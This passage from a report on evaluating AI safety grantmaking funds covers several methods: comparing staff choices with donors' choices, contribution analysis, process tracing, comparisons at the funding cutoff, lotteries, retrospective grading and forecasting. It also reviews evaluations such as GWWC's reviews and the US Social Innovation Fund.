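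| Need | Most projects would not happen without the fund | How many of the 30 best rejected applicants do their project within a year anyway | At most 12 | December 2028 | Move to projects that other funders avoid |
| Work | Grantees finish what they promised | Outside reviewers check each promised result | At least 30 of 50 | June 2029 | Change the kind of project or the people who choose |
| Uptake | Companies or governments use the results | Users confirm in writing a decision that relied on them | At least 5 of 50 projects | December 2030 | Fund only projects with a named user |
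| Risk | Those decisions make a catastrophe less likely | A panel that includes critics weighs each decision, counting any speed-up of AI | A net benefit in at least 80% | June 2031 | Stop funding that kind of work |

For the choice test, the donors choose their own 50 projects from the same applications before they see the staff's list. If the lists share 20 projects, each has 30 that the other lacks. Specialists then compare these in pairs, one from each list, without knowing who chose which. Staff who choose no better than the donors would still reach the threshold, which is to have their project preferred in 20 of the 30 pairs, about 5% of the time. If specialists prefer the staff's choices 70% of the time, the fund would still miss the threshold about 27% of the time. The fund gets a second chance because it would miss two years running only about 7% of the time.

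The fund should close after a second miss, because the donors could then choose just as well themselves and save the $500,000. This rule assumes that they have the time to choose and would give the same amount without the fund. If a fund claims to attract new money, the table needs another row for that claim. The fund could ask each donor, before they join, to state in writing how much they would otherwise give to AI safety.

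The need test probably overstates how much grantees needed the fund. Rejected applicants are likely to be weaker than grantees, so they would find it harder to get money elsewhere. If most of them go ahead anyway, most grantees probably would have done so without the fund.

The fund will have given away $40 million by the time the uptake results arrive, so it should check earlier whether anyone wants the work. In June 2029 it could also count how many companies or government bodies have started trying out a grantee's results, and change course if none have.

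### Contribution analysis

Written confirmation from a user is useful, but a company may have had several reasons for its decision. The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for results with several causes, and *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) recommends it for programmes where an experiment isn't practical.

Say one of the fund's grantees builds a test for hidden flaws in AI models, and a company that uses the test later delays a release. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* sets out six steps, which an evaluator could apply to this case as follows:

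1. Decide what to ask and how sure the answer has to be. If a $200,000 grant could not plausibly have influenced the delay, stop here.
2. Write down how the grant might have led to the delay, and what else might explain it, such as pressure from a regulator or a fault in the product.
3. Collect the evidence that already exists for each link and each rival explanation.
4. Put together an account of what happened, and ask people who disagree with it where it is weakest.
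5. Look for new evidence on the weak links, for example by interviewing the engineers who ran the test.
6. Revise the account, and go back to earlier steps if it still has gaps.

Evaluators used this method to study two forestry research centres in the Congo Basin. They described five ways in which research might have improved forest management in six countries, then interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies.

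This situation resembles AI safety, where researchers also hope to influence standards that other people write and enforce. But BetterEvaluation warns that contribution analysis can't establish how large an effect was. It could show that the fund reasonably deserves some credit for the delay, but not whether the fund's choices were 5% better than its donors' choices, which a donor paying a 5% fee needs to know.

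### Tracing a single case

Process tracing examines one case in more detail. The evaluator asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. The 2018 study of collective impact used this method to check rival explanations.

In the example of the delayed release, the evaluator might start by assuming a 50% chance that the grantee's test mattered. An engineer then shares an email she sent before the delay, citing the test as a reason to wait. Such an email might have a 60% chance of existing if the test mattered and a 10% chance if it didn't. The odds that the test mattered are now six to one, a probability of about 86%.

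The evaluator then finds minutes showing that managers already favoured a delay before anyone ran the test. The evaluator estimates a 10% chance that such minutes would exist if the test mattered and a 50% chance if it didn't. The odds that the test mattered therefore drop from 6 to 1 to 1.2 to 1 (6 × 0.2), or about 55%. The percentages are judgements, but writing them down lets a critic challenge a particular one.

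Process tracing can give good evidence that one grant made a difference, but it can't show how often grants do, especially if a fund picks the case after a success, as Manifund did with Timaeus. A fund could instead pick five grants at random each year and have an outsider trace all of them, including any that achieved nothing.

### Comparing applicants at the funding line

A fund that scores its applications can compare applicants who scored just above its cut-off for funding with those who scored just below. The two groups should be similar, so a large difference in what they do later is probably due to the grant. To make the comparison, the fund keeps every score, records the cut-off, and follows both groups for the same length of time. Someone outside the fund then grades what each applicant achieved, without being told who got the money.

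The Long-Term Future Fund had scores suitable for this kind of test. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* reports that the fund's cut-off for an application's average score was between 2.0 and 2.5 for some years before it rose to 2.9. An application that averaged 2.6 would therefore have passed in one year and failed in another, so applications with the same score can also be compared across years. But if the fund raised its cut-off because money was scarce, rejected applicants may also have found it harder to get money elsewhere.

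The difficulty is that few cases can be compared. If a fund makes 50 grants a year, perhaps ten grantees are close enough to the funding cutoff to compare with the ten nearest applicants below it. The table is based on the assumption that 30% of those who just missed out complete their projects anyway. It shows how many of those who just got in would have to complete theirs for the fund to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

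| Years of applications combined | Applicants on each side | Completion without a grant | Completion needed with a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30% | 87% |
| 4 | 40 | 30% | 61% |
| 10 | 100 | 30% | 49% |
| 36 | 355 | 30% | 40% |

After one year, the fund could reliably detect an effect only if a grant nearly tripled the completion rate. It would need 36 years to detect a rise from 30% to 40%. Widening the group on each side would add cases but make the applicants less alike, so the evaluator would have to separate the effect of the money from the difference in quality.

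Even a clear result would apply only to grants near the funding cutoff. A fund that expects a few outstanding grants to produce most of its value could have a weak effect at the cutoff and still be excellent. The comparison is most useful for deciding whether to make more or fewer grants.

### Drawing lots

Drawing lots removes the remaining difference in quality between funded and unfunded applications. Staff first fund the applications they are sure about and reject the weak ones. If 20 similar applications are left and there is money for 10, they draw the winners at random. They then follow all 20, and an outsider grades the results without knowing who won.

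If staff can't tell which of the 20 projects are better, the fund loses nothing on average by choosing among them at random. Projects that might do harm should be left out of the draw, because a careful second review of them is worth more than what the fund would learn by including them.

One fund's lottery, like the comparison at the funding line, would have too small a sample, but several funds could pool their results. Five funds running the same lottery would have 50 winners and 50 losers each year, enough to detect a rise in the project completion rate from 30% to 57%. After four years, they could detect a rise from 30% to 43%. The funds would have to agree on what counts as completing a project. They would also have to tell each other which losers they later funded, because a loser who gets money from another fund in the group makes the grant look less valuable.

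### Scoring old grants

Funds can learn from past grants without waiting years for new results. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made at least two years earlier. He left out another five because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
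| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. In his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes also succeeded, the success rate by number of grants would be 74%. He found that some grantees with no visible results had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so an evaluator who relies on web searches will underrate such projects.

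One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine after the grant averaged 107,000. But as Sempere noted, the grant's value depends on whether viewers become researchers or donors, or whether the videos change society in some broader way, which he couldn't measure. For a community centre in Moscow, he relied mostly on the organiser's own account.

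Sempere knew how each project had turned out, so he could judge the results but not whether the fund had chosen wisely at the time. A blind test would need two groups of outsiders. One would score the original applications, including rejected ones, without knowing what happened next. The other would grade the results of the funded projects without seeing any scores. If the fund's scores matched these grades better than the first group's scores did, its staff would have shown better judgement than that group, at least among the projects it funded.

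Manifund's public record is suitable for a test because it lists 331 regrants to 201 projects, many with the regrantor's written reasons. The scorers would have to be people who don't follow the field closely, because anyone who does would recognise projects such as Timaeus.

A fund with fifty graded grants could detect a link between scores and results only if it were fairly strong, with a correlation of at least about 0.39. In the medical grants that Fang and colleagues studied, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity, a correlation of 0.1. A fund would need about 780 graded grants to detect a link that weak.

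### Recording forecasts

Grantmakers can also test their own judgement by writing down, before each grant, the chance that the project will reach a stated goal by a stated date. Someone then checks every forecast when its date arrives. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average of the squared gaps between the forecasts and what happened (counting success as 1 and failure as 0), so a lower score is better.

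A grantmaker might give 25 projects an 80% chance of success and another 25 a 40% chance. If 20 of the first group and 10 of the second succeed, her Brier score is 0.20. Someone who knew only that 60% of projects succeed, and forecast 60% for all 50, would get a worse score of 0.24. The grantmaker can therefore tell stronger projects from weaker ones.

Forecasting whether grants will meet their goals is probably the easiest of the designs to run, since a forecast takes a few minutes and some goals are due within months. It can't show whether the goals were worth reaching or whether the grant was needed. Grantmakers could partly test the need for a grant by forecasting which rejected applicants will go ahead anyway.

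*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) found that Longview Philanthropy's grantmakers made forecasts for some grants, but Longview didn't require them and checked them only when it renewed a grant. Checking only renewed grants can give a misleading record. If a funder renews 30 of 50 grants, and 27 of those 30 reached their goals but only 6 of the other 20 did, the success rate is 90% among the renewed grants but 66% across all 50.

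### Giving What We Can's reviews

Townsend's report was part of Giving What We Can's attempt to find out which funds deserve donors' trust. In 2023 the organisation reviewed six charity evaluators and grantmakers, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Researchers spent about ten working days on each review, including planning and discussion.

The evaluators of Longview's fund read its internal procedures and donor documents, and saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants and investigations. Townsend was surprised by the size of Longview's network of advisers and by how actively it looked for projects. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two well-qualified outsiders and made later funding depend on the first year's results. Townsend looked for missing considerations and found no significant ones, but he had to trust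 Longview and its advisers on most of the technical points.

Townsend also checked an older grant for which Longview had forecast how the grantee would do, and the grantee had done at least as well as forecast. Other investigations were less thorough, and one hardly discussed how large the grant should be. Longview had no fixed measure of a grant's benefit and no set standard for approval. It told Townsend that with so few grants it could rank them against each other, and he accepted this.

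The Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic way of choosing among them, according to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. But the fund recorded too little of its reasoning and responded to applicants too slowly, mainly because applications had grown faster than its staff. Giving What We Can found no justifiable reason to prefer either this fund or the other fund it had evaluated, so it recommended both and split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them.

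These reviews are useful checks on procedure, but they don't show that either fund chose better than donors would have. Townsend saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then left unfunded, so he could say little about how well Longview rejected projects. He also disclosed a conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had started the Emerging Challenges Fund, asked Longview to run it, and written its public reports. Those reports left out the arguments against each grant, although Longview's internal documents usually included them.

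An outside review can still improve a funder. In 2023, Giving What We Can declined to recommend a grant programme run by Animal Charity Evaluators, an animal welfare group. The group changed the programme in response and won a recommendation the next year, as it explained in the discussion of *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*. The two AI safety funds did not get a second review. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed one among Giving What We Can's next priorities, but by late 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund had closed and Longview was closing the other fund.

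### Estimating the value of training programmes

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned models to quantify what training programmes and events achieve. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, a year of research weighted by its quality and relevance. The models estimate how many such years a programme adds compared with what its participants would have done anyway, then divide by the programme's cost.

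The estimate was 26 of these years for a $65,000 prize for detecting hidden flaws in AI models, or about 390 per $1 million. It was 150 years for a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference, or 29,000 per $1 million. That is about $35 for a year of research, which looks implausibly low. A small change in the assumed number of guests influenced by the event would change the estimate enormously.

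*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* warns that most of its assumptions were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought". The modellers had not discussed the figures for one of the programmes with its main organisers. Because they published their code, a reader was able to check it and asked in the comments where a tenfold difference in ability came from, since every ability setting in the published files was 1.

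The models are therefore better for finding out which assumptions matter than for ranking programmes. The Center for AI Safety said it wanted them to support decisions, not determine them. A programme could replace the guesses with data one at a time, for example by following rejected applicants to see how many became researchers anyway.

Later work has relied more on case studies and outside reviews. The research group Arb began evaluating AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-heavy training programme whose ninth edition had 133 participants and two organisers, according to *My guess for the most cost effective AI Safety projects*. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* noticed that many people in its stories changed direction after personal encouragement, often at workshops or other events. Such stories suggest what to measure, but they are unlikely to include people who received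 the same encouragement and did nothing.

### An attempt at a GiveWell for AI safety

Manifund also explored whether it could publish detailed evaluations of AI safety charities, as GiveWell does for global health. One person spent about 20 hours on this and, because there were more than 50 organisations to consider, narrowed the search to 13 nonprofits working on the safety of AI systems far more capable than people. Six of the 13 were openly asking for donations, and five of those six had sought money on Manifund.

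Manifund's attempt to evaluate AI safety groups stopped before it produced a ranking or any estimate of cost-effectiveness. Often the only public information about a group was its own fundraising appeal, and donors could not tell whether larger funders had rejected the group or it had never applied to them. Manifund also lacked the staff to evaluate every group by hand. GiveWell can start from trials that measure deaths from malaria, but AI safety has nothing similar. Publishing the reasons that large funders already have for their decisions would be an easier first step.

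### The US Social Innovation Fund

Between 2010 and 2016, the US government tested a group of intermediaries through its Social Innovation Fund. The fund gave federal money to experienced grantmaking nonprofits, which passed it on to local groups working on health, jobs and young people. Intermediaries had to match each federal dollar, and the local groups had to match the combined amount, so $1 million of federal money could support $4 million of work. Every local group also had to take part in a formal evaluation, according to *Social Innovation Fund*.

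The government hired a consultancy, ICF International, to study the intermediaries themselves. ICF surveyed them on 14 measures of how they worked and compared them with applicants that the fund had rejected and with a national sample of grantmaking nonprofits. The intermediaries reported improvement on 13 of the 14 measures between 2009 and 2014, according to AmeriCorps' *Strengthening Organizational Capacity and Practices for High Performing Nonprofit Organizations*. In these comparisons, the fund had a large effect on the intermediaries' ability to evaluate programmes, a medium effect on how they supported and expanded local groups, and a small effect on how they chose those groups.

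The large effect is believable but not surprising, because the fund required evaluation. The small effect matters more here, since a large part of the case for an AI safety intermediary is that it chooses projects well. The intermediaries were also reporting on themselves. In Bridgespan's *Unbroken News* (2016), the fund's first director acknowledges that the results other than evaluation were more mixed, especially when the comparison was with rejected applicants. That is probably the fairer comparison, because those applicants had also wanted to join the programme.

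ICF also reviewed the first 26 of nearly 100 evaluations of local programmes. It found that 85% of the programmes had worked as planned and improved at least some of the outcomes they aimed at. That standard is fairly easy to meet. If evaluators measure five independent outcomes for a useless programme, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to improve. Only four of the evaluations covered cost-effectiveness.

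All this evidence took money and effort. Patrick Lester, who directs the Social Innovation Research Center and wrote a report on the fund, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many recipients had struggled with the matching rules, the demand for detailed evidence and federal regulations. The assessment shows that a funder can get intermediaries to evaluate their grantees by making it a condition of funding. But it didn't compare the local groups the intermediaries chose with those the government or private donors would have chosen, so it can't show whether using intermediaries was worthwhile.

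### Why such tests are rare

Many AI safety grants are confidential. The Long-Term Future Fund paid 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and 52 grantees, who accounted for $1.41 million, asked it not to report their grants publicly, according to its payout report. In the next 11 months, another 13 grantees asked for no report and 25 asked to stay anonymous, according to *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. Sempere also kept most of his grades private, because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk and because he might be wrong. An evaluator could get round this by reading a fund's files in confidence and publishing only totals.

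A fund that depends on rare successes also has too few of them to be judged by their number. If one grant in 100 is outstanding, a fund that makes 50 grants a year has a 61% chance of making no outstanding ones in a given year. A bad fund and an excellent one could easily have the same record for several years. By the time their records differ, the people who chose the grants may have left, as most of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had before it closed.

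Busy grantmakers also have little reason to follow up on past decisions. In the invented fund, checking on 50 grantees and 30 rejected applicants at four hours each would take 320 hours. A grantmaker who grants $30 million in a 2,000-hour year averages $15,000 an hour, so 320 hours of follow-up would delay $4.8 million of grants. An outsider paid $150 an hour could do the same work for $48,000, less than half a percent of what the fund gives away. Sempere suggested cutting the cost further by using the progress reports that grantees already send.

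Funders who evaluate themselves choose what to count and how to value it. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* raised the value that Giving What We Can and its partners should credit to each new trial pledge, a temporary promise to donate, from $1,000 to $2,000. There may be good reasons for the change, and the evaluation states the limits of its estimates openly, but the change doubles the credit for the same number of pledges. To stop a fund from changing the measure later, donors can agree on the thresholds before the first grant and hire the evaluator themselves.
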